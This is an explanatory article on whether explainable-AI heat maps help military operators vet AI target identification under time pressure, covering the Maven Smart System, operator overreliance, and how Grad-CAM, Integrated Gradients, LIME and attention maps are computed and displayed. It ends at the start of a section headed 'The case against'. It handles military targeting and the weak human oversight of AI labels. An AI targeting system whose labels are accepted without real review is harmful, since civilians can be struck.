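# Do explainable AI visualisations help human operators judge AI target identification under time pressure?

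## The operator's task and how help is measured

Explainable AI is a group of methods intended to show people why a machine-learning system produced a particular output. For image classifiers, the usual product is a saliency map, or heat map, which overlays colour on the parts of the image that the method estimates contributed most to the output. Grad-CAM is the best-known way of making one. A related visualisation, the attention map, shows the weights that a transformer (a newer kind of network) gives to patches of the image.

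Target identification means deciding what an object in sensor imagery is, for example a tank, a truck or a mine. Armed forces have automatic target recognition (ATR) software that makes a first pass by detecting and classifying possible targets in sensor data. A human operator must then accept or reject its proposals, often in very little time. It is still unclear whether operators do this better with a heat map. Few experiments have combined heat maps, military targets and time pressure, so most of the evidence comes from studies with only one or two of them.

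### What the operator does

A classifier, a program that has learned from many labelled examples, processes a single image from a drone, satellite or radar. It outputs a label ("tank") and usually a confidence score, a number for how strongly its computation favoured that label. The display puts a box around the object and, if the system has a saliency map, adds the map's colouring to the image. The operator then accepts the label, rejects it, or asks for more information, such as another pass by the drone, a radar image of the same spot or a colleague's opinion. Asking for more takes time, so a deadline pushes the operator towards accepting or rejecting the label without it.

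A score of 0.9 means a nine-in-ten chance that the label is right only if someone has checked the scores against known answers in similar conditions. Military Times reports that in 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting AI was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, although its confidence score was 90%. An operator who trusted that score and accepted every label would have been wrong about three times in four. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the AI's results, attributed them to the wrong training data.

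Accepting a label does not by itself order a strike. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its targeting software, lists the steps the corps practises in exercises: soldiers find possible targets, identify and locate them, filter them down to the lawful ones, rank these, assign them to firing units and fire. Identification comes early in this sequence, so later checks can catch an error, but the people doing those checks start from a label that somebody has already approved.

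### Maven in 2026

The software in Probasco's study is the Maven Smart System, the best-documented public example of AI identification in use in 2026. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, "Maven" is the whole programme, including its ATR models. The Maven Smart System is the platform that displays the models' output beside many other feeds, and Palantir is its main software contractor. Probasco classes the platform as a decision-support system. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) distinguishes such systems from automated weapons, which have some ability to select or engage targets by themselves.

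The system draws a yellow box around each potential target that its computer-vision models find in satellite or drone video. Analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating the labels, a process that CSIS calls quick and straightforward. A user can then select a detection, compare the available strike assets by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike from the same interface. The system also contains large language models. According to Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, computer vision finds the targets, and the language models speed up the steps around the decision.

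CSIS describes boxes and labels but mentions no saliency map. Based on this public description, the Maven operator already has the AI's label, and a saliency map would add to it.

The system is widely but unevenly used. *The Brain of the Battlefield*, from the US military's media service, DVIDS, describes the Army's V Corps using it as a "digital spotter" in a 2026 exercise. But SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026*, which argues for faster adoption, finds that US defence and intelligence organisations still rely mostly on human-centred workflows to analyse imagery.

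In the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS puts at ten times what was possible before the system existed. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on Project Maven and whom Bateman interviewed in March, counted about 6,000 after ten days and 7,800 by the time of the interview. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), citing CSIS, says the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 after one month, or roughly 430 a day.

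All of these are counts of targets struck, so they don't show how many labels operators reviewed or rejected, or how long each review took. Manson distinguishes targets that planners chose in advance from "dynamic" ones, which move or turn up during the fighting, but she doesn't say how many were of each kind.

Probasco reports that army leaders hope to use the system to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, where a "decision" means choosing or dismissing a target. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, repeated the goal in a 2025 speech (Breaking Defense, 2025). One person working alone would have 3.6 seconds per decision. The 18th Airborne's targeting cell had about 20 people, and if they split the decisions evenly, with one person on each, they would have 72 seconds per decision. These times are calculated from a goal, and nobody has published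 measured review times to compare them with.

People with knowledge of the work have given similar accounts. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review the material is "exceedingly small". *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, relays one officer's account of approving the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

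### How accurate are the labels?

Maven's accuracy is widely reported as about 60%, against 84% for human analysts, falling below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times repeated these figures in the present tense in March 2026, but they come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that report published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the 60% came from tests, that the 84% belongs to analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, and that the training data leaned towards deserts. The figures predate the Iran war by more than a year and describe earlier models. CSIS holds that performance has "improved dramatically" since an assessment of the 2023–2024 exercises, but gives no accuracy figure. According to Newsmax, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how the system had performed in the war, so nobody outside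 the programme can say with confidence how accurate it was in 2026.

If a system correctly identifies 60% of the objects in a test, it has missed or misnamed the other 40%. An operator looking at a label needs a different number, the share of labels on the screen that are right. Kraus gives a number of that kind for Maven's early deployment in Somalia, where more than half of the AI's detections were incorrect. Converting the first number into the second would require knowing how often the software flagged things that were not targets, and neither account of the 2024 figure includes that.

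### Measures of reliance

Researchers score the operator in two ways. In the older way, they compare the operator's report only with whether a target is present. Reporting a target that is present counts as a hit, and reporting one when there is none counts as a false alarm.

The other way of scoring takes account of what the AI proposed. It measures overreliance as the share of wrong AI outputs that the operator accepts, and underreliance as the share of right outputs that the operator rejects. The two ways of scoring do not always correspond. If the software misses a camouflaged launcher and the operator goes along with it, that is overreliance, but it produces a miss and no false alarm.

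Automation bias and algorithm aversion are possible causes of these errors. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice over other evidence. Experimenters have looked for it in both soldiers and civilians. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, published a fictional account of a strike, *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, in which an analyst has three minutes to review the evidence behind a man's risk score, skips part of it and confirms the score. That evidence is mostly phone and social media data, so the story illustrates the deadline better than the image task. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount advice because it comes from a machine.

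A count of overreliance does not prove automation bias. If a truck looks like a tank in a blurred image, an operator who accepts the AI's label "tank" might have made the same mistake without the AI. To show the bias, an experiment also needs evidence such as the same operator's answer before seeing the label.

The task the experimenter sets also matters. In an image-focused task, people say what the image shows, while in an AI-focused task they say what the AI will do or whether it is flawed. The operator's job is image-focused, because "accept" is the right answer if the object is a tank, whatever the classifier's reasons were. But the same soldiers may also do AI-focused work. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm had got worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. A heat map showing that a classifier depends on sand in the background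 might be very useful for that work and still do little for someone who has a few seconds to decide about one vehicle, so a good result on one kind of task is weak evidence about the other.

### What to compare the map with

A saliency map explains the AI's label, so an operator who gets the map also gets the label. If a study compares people who have both with people who have neither, any improvement may come entirely from the label. In a fair comparison, one group gets the label and the map and the other gets only the label, with the same images, AI errors, confidence scores and time limit for both.

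Comparing operators who have both the label and the map with unaided operators can overstate the map's value. In a hypothetical example, unaided operators are right 80% of the time, operators with the label 89.5%, and operators with the label and the map 91.2%. Operators with both do 11.2 percentage points better than unaided operators, but the map adds only 1.7 of those points because the label alone adds 9.5.

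The choice also matches the decision a military buyer faces. Maven already supplies labels, so someone deciding whether to add heat maps to such a display needs to know whether labels with maps work better than labels alone, not whether AI with maps beats no AI.

Comparing an aided operator with an unaided one is useful for testing whether the whole system is worth fielding. Comparing the aided operator with the AI alone is also useful, because the AI can perform better without the human.

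### One hundred identifications

In another invented example, an AI labels 100 objects as military vehicles. Ninety of the labels are right, and the other ten objects are civilian vehicles. With the label alone, the operator accepts 95% of the right labels and rejects 40% of the wrong ones. With a map, the operator accepts 98% of the right labels and rejects 30% of the wrong ones.

| Average result per 100 identifications | Label alone | Label plus map |
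|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 85.5 | 88.2 |
| Right labels rejected (underreliance) | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Wrong labels rejected | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong labels accepted (overreliance) | 6 | 7 |
| Accuracy of the operator's decisions | 89.5% | 91.2% |

Accuracy goes up by 1.7 points even though the operator catches fewer of the AI's errors. This happens because 90 of the 100 labels are right, so a small percentage gain on those outweighs a larger percentage loss on the ten wrong ones. An operator who accepted every label without looking would score 90%, better than the careful operator with the label alone, but would catch no errors.

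Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such yes-or-no judgements, measures separately how well the operator tells right labels from wrong ones and how readily the operator accepts any label. In this example, accepting a right label is a hit and accepting a wrong one is a false alarm. Discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. With the map, d′ rises from 1.39 to 1.53. The threshold for accepting a label, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], falls from −0.95 to −1.29, which means the operator accepts labels more readily. The map therefore made the operator slightly better at telling right labels from wrong ones, but for the ten wrong labels the greater readiness to accept outweighed this improvement, so the operator accepted more of them.

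The map's effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If the operator's four rates stay the same and the AI is right 70% of the time, the map lowers accuracy from 78.5% to 77.6%. The map improves accuracy only when the AI is right more than about 77% of the time. Real operators would probably trust a worse AI less, which would change their rates, but a result from a study with a very accurate classifier may still not carry over to snow, smoke or camouflage.

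Accuracy treats wrong rejections and wrong acceptances as equally bad. A wrong rejection leaves a military vehicle in place, which may go on to kill people, while a wrong acceptance can send a missile at a civilian truck. In the example, the map prevents 2.7 wrong rejections per 100 identifications and adds one wrong acceptance, so it is worth having only if a wrong acceptance is less than 2.7 times as bad as a wrong rejection. That ratio is hard to defend when the people in the truck are civilians and the operator could have asked for a second look. Over 1,000 identifications, operators using the map would approve ten more civilian vehicles as targets, before any later check.

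*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 US raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, during which Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war killed far more people, but accounts so far attribute it to outdated records rather than image recognition.

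An experiment on heat maps therefore has to report separately how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers and how often they rejected its right ones, with and without the map. With only a single accuracy figure, a reader could not tell the operator in the right-hand column from one who had become better at catching mistakes.

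## How Grad-CAM and attention maps are computed

A second calculation produces the heat map after the classifier has produced its label. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed one such calculation for convolutional networks, a common family of image classifiers. Grad-CAM leaves the network unchanged and uses its score for one class and its feature maps, which are small grids of numbers that the network computes on the way to that score.

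### Feature maps

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values. A convolutional network slides a small block of weights, called a filter, across this grid. At every position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is high where the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as a dark area beside a light one. The network usually sets negative sums to zero, and the resulting grid is that filter's feature map.

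Each layer has many filters. Later layers apply their filters to the feature maps of the layer before, so they can respond to combinations of simpler patterns, such as several edges that form a wheel. The network learns its filters from labelled examples, so nobody assigns them meanings, and many late feature maps respond to patterns with no everyday name. The feature maps also shrink from layer to layer. A late one may have only 7 or 14 cells on each side, and each cell's value depends on a large area of the image.

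Selvaraju and colleagues take the feature maps from the last convolutional layer. Earlier layers keep more spatial detail but respond to simple local patterns, and the layers after the last convolutional one often discard information about position entirely. When the researchers tried progressively earlier layers, the heat maps located objects less accurately.

### Grad-CAM step by step

Suppose the classifier has labelled a vehicle "tank". The calculation then goes as follows:

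1. Take the network's score for "tank", before the network converts its scores into probabilities.
2. For every cell of every late feature map, find the gradient of that score, which is the rate at which the score would change if the cell's value increased slightly.
3. Average the gradients over each feature map, which gives one weight per map. A positive weight means that more of the map's pattern would, on average, raise the tank score.
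4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results cell by cell.
5. Set negative totals to zero.
6. Enlarge the small grid to the size of the image, convert its values to colours and lay them over the image.

The formula for the weights is:

αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The formula for the map is:

Lᶜ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ)

Here c is the class, "tank", and yᶜ is its score. Aᵏ is feature map number k, Aᵏᵢⱼ is its value in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in the feature map. The fraction ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ is the gradient from step 2, and αₖᶜ is the weight of feature map k for class c. The symbol Σ means "add up over". ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and Lᶜ is the finished map.

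One simple type of network computes its score by averaging each late feature map into a single number, multiplying each average by a learned weight and adding up the results. Selvaraju and colleagues prove that Grad-CAM recovers these learned weights, up to a constant factor. The cells of the weighted sum in step 4 then account for the whole score, apart from any constant that the network adds. In other networks, more layers come between the feature maps and the score, and Grad-CAM's weights are a straight-line approximation to what those layers do.

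Grad-CAM needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, so it adds little delay for an operator waiting for the picture.

### A 2×2 example

A very simple network might have only two late feature maps of four cells each. Feature map 1 responds to tracks. Written row by row, its values are [2, 0; 0, 0], where the 2 marks tracks in the top left of the image. Feature map 2 responds to a cargo bed. Its values are [0, 0; 0, 4], where the 4 marks a cargo bed in the bottom right.

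The weights for "tank" are 0.5 for feature map 1 and −0.25 for feature map 2. The weight of 0.5 could be the average of the gradients [0.8, 0.4; 0.4, 0.4]. The negative weight means a stronger response to a cargo bed would lower the tank score.

Multiplying gives [1, 0; 0, 0] and [0, 0; 0, −1], and the sum is [1, 0; 0, −1]. The evidence for "tank" in one corner is as strong as the evidence against it in the other. Step 5 turns the −1 into zero, so the final map is [1, 0; 0, 0]. The operator sees colour on the tracks and nothing on the cargo bed, although the cargo bed is the strongest evidence in the image against the label.

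Selvaraju and colleagues included this step because they wanted the map to locate the object, and they expected negative values to belong to other objects in the picture. They tested the choice by drawing a box around the largest highlighted region and comparing it with the object's true position. Without the step, the error rate rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is good evidence that the step helps find a cat in a photograph that also contains a dog. An operator deciding whether a vehicle is a tank or a truck has a different problem, because the evidence for both labels may lie on the same vehicle.

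The same researchers describe a variant that recovers the lost evidence by reversing the sign of the gradients. The weights in the example become −0.5 and 0.25, the sum becomes [−1, 0; 0, 1] and the map becomes [0, 0; 0, 1]. A display could show this map beside the ordinary one, or show a separate Grad-CAM map for "truck", but either would give a hurried operator a second picture to read.

Averaging the gradients also discards information about where they occur. If the gradients for feature map 1 were [0, 0; 0, 2], their average would still be 0.5, and Grad-CAM would still colour the top left. But the gradient there would be zero, so a slightly stronger response to the tracks would leave the tank score unchanged. Tests of faithfulness measure how well real maps match what the network computed.

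### The size of one cell

Many networks shrink a 224×224 image to feature maps of 7×7 cells. When the software stretches the Grad-CAM grid back over the image, each cell covers 32×32 pixels. If one pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, a cell is 9.6 metres across, which is longer than the hull of a typical tank. The whole vehicle can fall inside a single cell, along with some of the ground around it. A heatmap this coarse cannot separate the turret from the tracks, or the vehicle from its shadow.

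Enlarging the map usually makes it look more detailed than it is, because the software interpolates between the centres of neighbouring cells and turns a grid of squares into smooth patches. Each patch peaks at the centre of a cell, so a difference of a few pixels in the peak's position is not meaningful.

The networks in the original experiments produced 14×14 grids, which still caused problems with narrow objects. In one picture from Selvaraju and colleagues, the map failed to highlight bicycles, and they suggest the grid was too coarse to capture such thin shapes. A gun barrel seen from above poses the same problem. In another picture, the map highlighted people's faces but not their clothes, possibly because the faces were enough for the classification.

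Cropping the image around the detected vehicle helps. If the system enlarges the crop until the vehicle is 160 pixels long, a 7×7 map has five cells along the vehicle's length. This works only if the original image contains enough detail to enlarge.

Selvaraju and colleagues also offer Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a pixel-level gradient image. The result can show the stripes on a tiger cat, which the Grad-CAM map alone blurs into one patch.

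### Integrated Gradients and LIME

Integrated Gradients works on individual pixels. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) designed it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to address a weakness of plain gradients. A classifier's score for "tank" may be so high that small changes to the image no longer affect it, so the gradients are close to zero even for the pixels that produced the score.

Their remedy starts from a baseline, usually a black image, and brightens it in small steps until it becomes the real one. At each step the software computes the gradient for every pixel. It then averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

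IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In this formula x is the image, x′ is the baseline, xᵢ and x′ᵢ are the values of pixel i in each, and F is the classifier's output for the class. The number t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image, and the integral is the average over that path.

A one-pixel classifier from the same paper shows the effect. Its output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the pixel value goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At a pixel value of 2, the plain gradient is 0. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in pixel value, 2, gives 1, the full rise in the output. In general, the values the method assigns to the pixels add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the image and the baseline. Some of these values can be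 negative, so the map includes evidence against the label unless the display removes it.

Integrated gradients takes time to compute because it needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per image, according to Sundararajan and colleagues. The map also depends on the baseline. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows two baselines producing different maps for the same image. Sundararajan and colleagues argued from general principles that their method was the natural choice. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the claims of uniqueness, and it supplies new sets of principles that do single the method out. Such proofs do not establish which baseline suits a particular image.

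LIME, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the inside of the network. It divides the image into superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels, and makes many copies of the image with random sets of superpixels greyed out. The classifier scores every copy. LIME then fits a simple model that predicts the score by adding up one weight for each superpixel that is still visible. It picks the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

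Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which superpixels are visible in it. The term f(z) is the classifier's score for the copy, g(z′) is the simple model's prediction, and π(z) gives more influence to copies close to the original. The display usually highlights the superpixels with the largest positive weights.

The code published with LIME defaults to 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies, according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019). On a 224×224 image, 50 superpixels average about 1,000 pixels each, nearly the area of one cell in a 7×7 Grad-CAM map. But superpixels follow visible outlines, so they can fit a vehicle better than square cells do. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which lets people draw the patches by hand, reports that the automatic division fails when the image is noisy or the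 object is partly covered. Noise and partial cover are both common in military imagery, and camouflage netting is meant to provide such cover.

Access to the network may determine which method a buyer can use. Gradient methods are fast but require the network's internal values, and *The Sensitivity of Attribution Methods to Hyperparameters* (2020) points out that these may not be available. An armed force that buys a sealed system from a contractor could still use LIME, but would have to run the network many more times per image.

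### Attention maps in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches instead of sliding filters over it (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*). It converts each patch into a token, a list of numbers that the network can update. A 224×224-pixel image cut into 16×16-pixel patches gives a 14×14 grid of 196 tokens. The network adds a classification token, which belongs to no patch. After the last layer, it computes the label from this token alone.

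In every layer each token takes in information from the others. The network compares the tokens in pairs and calculates attention weights, which are never negative and add up to one for each receiving token. If the classification token gives a patch a weight of 0.3, 30% of the mixture it receives in that layer comes from that patch. An attention map shows the classification token's 196 patch weights in the 14×14 grid, enlarged to cover the image.

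The smallest network that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe has 12 layers, each with 12 parallel sets of weights, or heads. It therefore produces 144 attention maps for a single image, and the display has to select or combine them. The tokens no longer stand for separate patches by the last layer, so maps from that layer are ambiguous, even though it seems a natural choice. The token that began as a patch of road has taken in information from the vehicle beside it, and a high weight on it may reflect the road or the vehicle.

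Attention rollout tries to trace the weights back to the original patches. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, developed it for language models, and others later applied it to images. It first averages the heads in each layer. Each layer also carries the token's old content forward and adds the new mixture to it, so rollout counts the two equally:

M = 0.5W + 0.5I

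W is the table of average attention weights in the layer, and I is the table in which every token gives all its weight to itself. Rollout then multiplies the tables from the first layer to the last:

Rₗ = Mₗ × Rₗ₋₁

Mₗ is the table M for layer l, and Rₗ is the accumulated result up to that layer, starting with R₁ = M₁. Suppose the classification token has a weight of 0.4 for patch 5 in layer 2, and patch 5 has a weight of 0.5 for patch 9 in layer 1. The route through patch 5 contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the classification token's rollout weight for patch 9, and the matrix multiplication adds up the contributions from all such routes.

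Abnar and Zuidema checked the result on a small language model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They removed one word at a time and ranked the words by how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, the correlation with this ranking was 0.29 for raw attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. In a different model that classified the sentiment of sentences, every version of attention correlated only weakly with gradients.

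Rollout is an approximation, because the network never averages its heads or multiplies its attention tables together (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*). The calculation also leaves out everything the network does to a token's content between attention steps.

More important for an operator, the formulas don't include the class score, so for a given image rollout produces the same map whether the question is "why tank?" or "why truck?". Attention weights are also never negative, so a patch that counted against the label can appear as bright as one that counted for it. In the 2×2 example, Grad-CAM hides the cargo bed, whereas rollout could highlight it without showing that it was evidence for a truck. *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to weight the attention heads.

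Grad-CAM works directly on some transformers. Jia and colleagues apply it to Swin, a transformer that holds its information in grids that shrink from stage to stage, as in a convolutional network. Their images were 64×64, so the last grid had only 2×2 cells.

### Object detectors

The methods above explain one label for a whole image. A detector that draws boxes on an operator's screen produces many labels at once, each with its own box and score. To explain one label, the software starts from the class score for its box. Selvaraju and colleagues note that Grad-CAM works with any output for which the software can compute a gradient. Methods that alter the image also need a rule for matching boxes in the altered copies to the original box, because the box may move or disappear.

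A detector's box already shows where the vehicle is, so the map has to show more than that. A red patch that fills the box adds almost nothing, and this is likely when the map's cells are large.

*Towards Trustworthy Defense AI* (Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that processes 35 aerial images a second and recognises 12 classes of military assets. Its maps come from SHAP, a family of methods that divides the credit for a score among the parts of the input. One common form of SHAP builds on LIME. The system computes a map only for high-risk detections or when the operator requests one.

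A designer might choose that arrangement because some maps are slow to compute. If a detector handled 35 images a second and an explanation needed 1,000 altered copies, one map would take about 29 seconds, unless the hardware could process many copies at once. Even an operator with 72 seconds per decision would spend much of that time waiting.

### Radar and sonar

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from radar echoes. Metal surfaces and corners often appear as bright spots, and a vehicle casts a dark shadow where the beam cannot reach. The classifier receives the image as a grid of numbers, as it would any other image, so the same explanation methods apply. In *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) applied nine of them, including Integrated Gradients but not Grad-CAM, to six networks, using 128×128 radar images of ten types of military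 ground vehicle.

The maps varied so much between methods and networks that the researchers could not name a best method. A method related to LIME gave noisy maps because its patches were large squares that covered both the vehicle and the ground. For one truck, all nine methods put a bright spot at the tip of the vehicle. This agreement suggests the spot influenced the network's output, but a person still needs to know radar to identify it.

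With the usual black baseline, Integrated Gradients leaves a radar shadow blank on the map even if the label depended on it. A classifier can learn to use the shadow because it has the shape of the vehicle's outline. But shadow pixels are already close to black, so the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ in the formula is close to zero, whatever the gradient. Bauer and colleagues warn about this and recommend methods without a black baseline, such as plain gradient maps, for studying shadows. Sonar images of the seabed also contain shadows behind objects, so the same problem should arise when a classifier is used to detect mines. The remedy there may depend on how the software scales the image.

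Maps are also harder to produce and interpret when a network combines sensors. In *Visualizations of Fusion of Electro Optical (EO) and Passive Radio-Frequency (PRF) Data*, Vakil, Blasch and colleagues (2021) wanted to see how a network used camera images together with radio signals from the same vehicles. Their method accepted only one image at a time, and maps for the radio data alone were blank because the network did little better than guessing on that data. They therefore laid a plot of the radio signal over the processed camera image and trained a network on the combination. This produced usable maps, but positions on the signal plot do not correspond to positions on the ground, so a viewer has to know which layer a coloured area refers to.

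### Colour, threshold and overlay

To turn the finished grid of numbers into a picture, the software usually starts by rescaling each map separately, so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. A map that peaks at 0.01 then has the same red centre as one that peaks at 5. The operator can see which part of the image contributed most, but not whether the contribution was large. A fixed scale for all images would preserve the difference, but weak maps would look almost empty.

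Many tools use the "jet" colour scale, which runs from dark blue through green and yellow to red. The explanation tool TruLens uses it by default, with a blur and 50% opacity, according to its documentation, *Visualization Methods*. On this scale, the 2×2 example has one red cell and three blue ones. Two of the blue cells contained no evidence and the third contained the evidence against "tank", but the colours no longer show this difference.

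The meaning of a colour can change even within one paper. In the first figure of the Grad-CAM paper, red shows support for the label in the Grad-CAM maps, but blue shows support in the neighbouring occlusion maps, which record how the score changes when a patch of the image is covered.

A threshold hides every value below a chosen level. With cell values of 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, a threshold at 15% of the maximum keeps the first three, and one at 75% keeps only the first. Selvaraju and colleagues used 15% to draw boxes from their maps. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) shows a lighthouse photograph twice, once with a full Grad-CAM heat map and once with only the top 5% of the image marked. Marking a fixed percentage always covers the same area, whether the evidence was concentrated in one spot or spread over the whole scene. On a 7×7 grid, 5% is about two and a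 half cells.

The display code can also exaggerate differences without removing anything. The code printed in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) separates values above 75% of the maximum from the rest and weights the higher group four times as heavily. Before blurring, a pixel just above that threshold can have about three times the display value of a pixel just below it, even though their original values were almost equal.

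A coloured heat map also obscures the image beneath it. At 50% opacity, the map makes up half of what the operator sees at each point, and its brightest patch may hide the fine detail that separates a gun barrel from a pole. Captum, a software library for explanations, can instead show the heat map separately or use it to mask the image. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017) uses the map's values as a soft window, which leaves important areas visible and fades the rest. This keeps a vehicle's natural colours but can hide its surroundings, such as farm buildings.

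Researchers have begun to study these display choices. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, proposed corrections to naive displays and tested them on users, with medical images in mind. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that display style matters most when a map fits the object imperfectly, which is when an operator would most need to read it correctly. Two experiments that both report results for "Grad-CAM" may have shown people very different pictures if they displayed the maps differently.

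## Three positions on whether the maps help

Researchers disagree about whether any of these maps helps an operator. Supporters argue that a map reveals when the software is wrong. Critics argue that a map makes wrong labels look as convincing as right ones, and some critics would replace the opaque classifier altogether. Others think a map helps only if it lets the operator check the label on the screen.

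### The case for showing maps

The most influential version of this case comes from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which planned its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, 2021). In its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the agency asked for AI that people could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". The intended user was someone who depends on the AI's output, such as an intelligence analyst who needs to know why an algorithm picked out a certain activity.

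Applied to heat maps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Target-recognition software makes mistakes, so an operator has to know when to override it.
2. A map can show that the classifier relied on the wrong part of the image, which is a sign that the label may be wrong.
3. People tend to disregard advice they cannot inspect, so without an explanation they will also reject labels that are right.

If all three premises hold, a map should reduce both overreliance and underreliance.

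The least controversial position is that operators sometimes need to override the AI. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes analysts who have to weed out an algorithm's false alarms while the incoming data become less like what it learned from. *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, by Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues at the defence contractor Raytheon, makes the same point about automatic target recognition. It calls for explanations that either give operators more confidence in a result or show them when to override it.

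Kitware's *Understanding AI with Saliency Maps* (2022) is the clearest statement of the premise about wrong parts of the image. Kitware, a software company, led the work on the programme's public toolkit. Kitware argues that maps can expose a model that has had too little training, has been corrupted by an attacker through its training data, or has learned an irrelevant feature. In its example, two detectors find the same pedestrians in aerial images with similarly high confidence, but the maps for one centre on heads and feet, and those for the other on torsos.

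This might be very useful to someone choosing between the two detectors, which could fail in different conditions, but that is an AI-focused task. An operator also has to infer from the classifier's reliance on the wrong thing that a particular label is wrong, and that inference is often mistaken. For example, a classifier that recognises tanks by the tracks they leave in sand is relying on the wrong thing, but its label is still correct whenever the tracks lead to a tank.

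As for advice that people cannot inspect, DARPA predicted in 2016 that AI's inability to explain itself would limit its effectiveness. DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), from the Pentagon's operational test office, repeated this claim. The user studies in DARPA's explainable AI programme had about 12,700 participants. Matt Turek, who later managed the programme, reports in his slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, that users preferred AI that explained its decisions. This is weak support for the premise, because people can prefer explanations without making better decisions. It is also unclear whether operators discount the AI's labels to begin with, since the officer in Kraus's review who kept accepting them evidently did not.

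Turek's other findings are more mixed. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, but only if the task was hard enough for people to need help. The effort of interpreting them could also make performance worse. The slides pool many kinds of explanation, so they don't show how heat maps performed. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021), by one of the programme's teams, found that explanations shown after a decision did little to teach people which of two drones suited a mission.

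Gunning and Aha's example of a good explanation also gives more information than a heat map. An ordinary classifier outputs "cat" with a probability of 0.93. The explainable one adds that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws, and shows a picture of one of these features. A Grad-CAM map might colour the cat's face, but the viewer would have to guess which of the features mattered.

### What defence policy asks for

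The US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI include "traceable", "reliable" and "equitable". Stramandinoli and colleagues say that understanding the model is critical for "traceable" and "reliable". Kitware argues that maps serve "reliable" and "equitable", because they can reveal unintended bias and help establish when to trust a system.

"Traceable" means, among other things, that the relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology. NATO's 2021 AI strategy likewise calls for applications to be appropriately understandable. An armed force could try to meet either requirement with training, documentation and test results, and neither obliges it to put a heat map on an operator's screen. These policies therefore support the aim of explainability but don't show whether maps achieve it.

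### The case against

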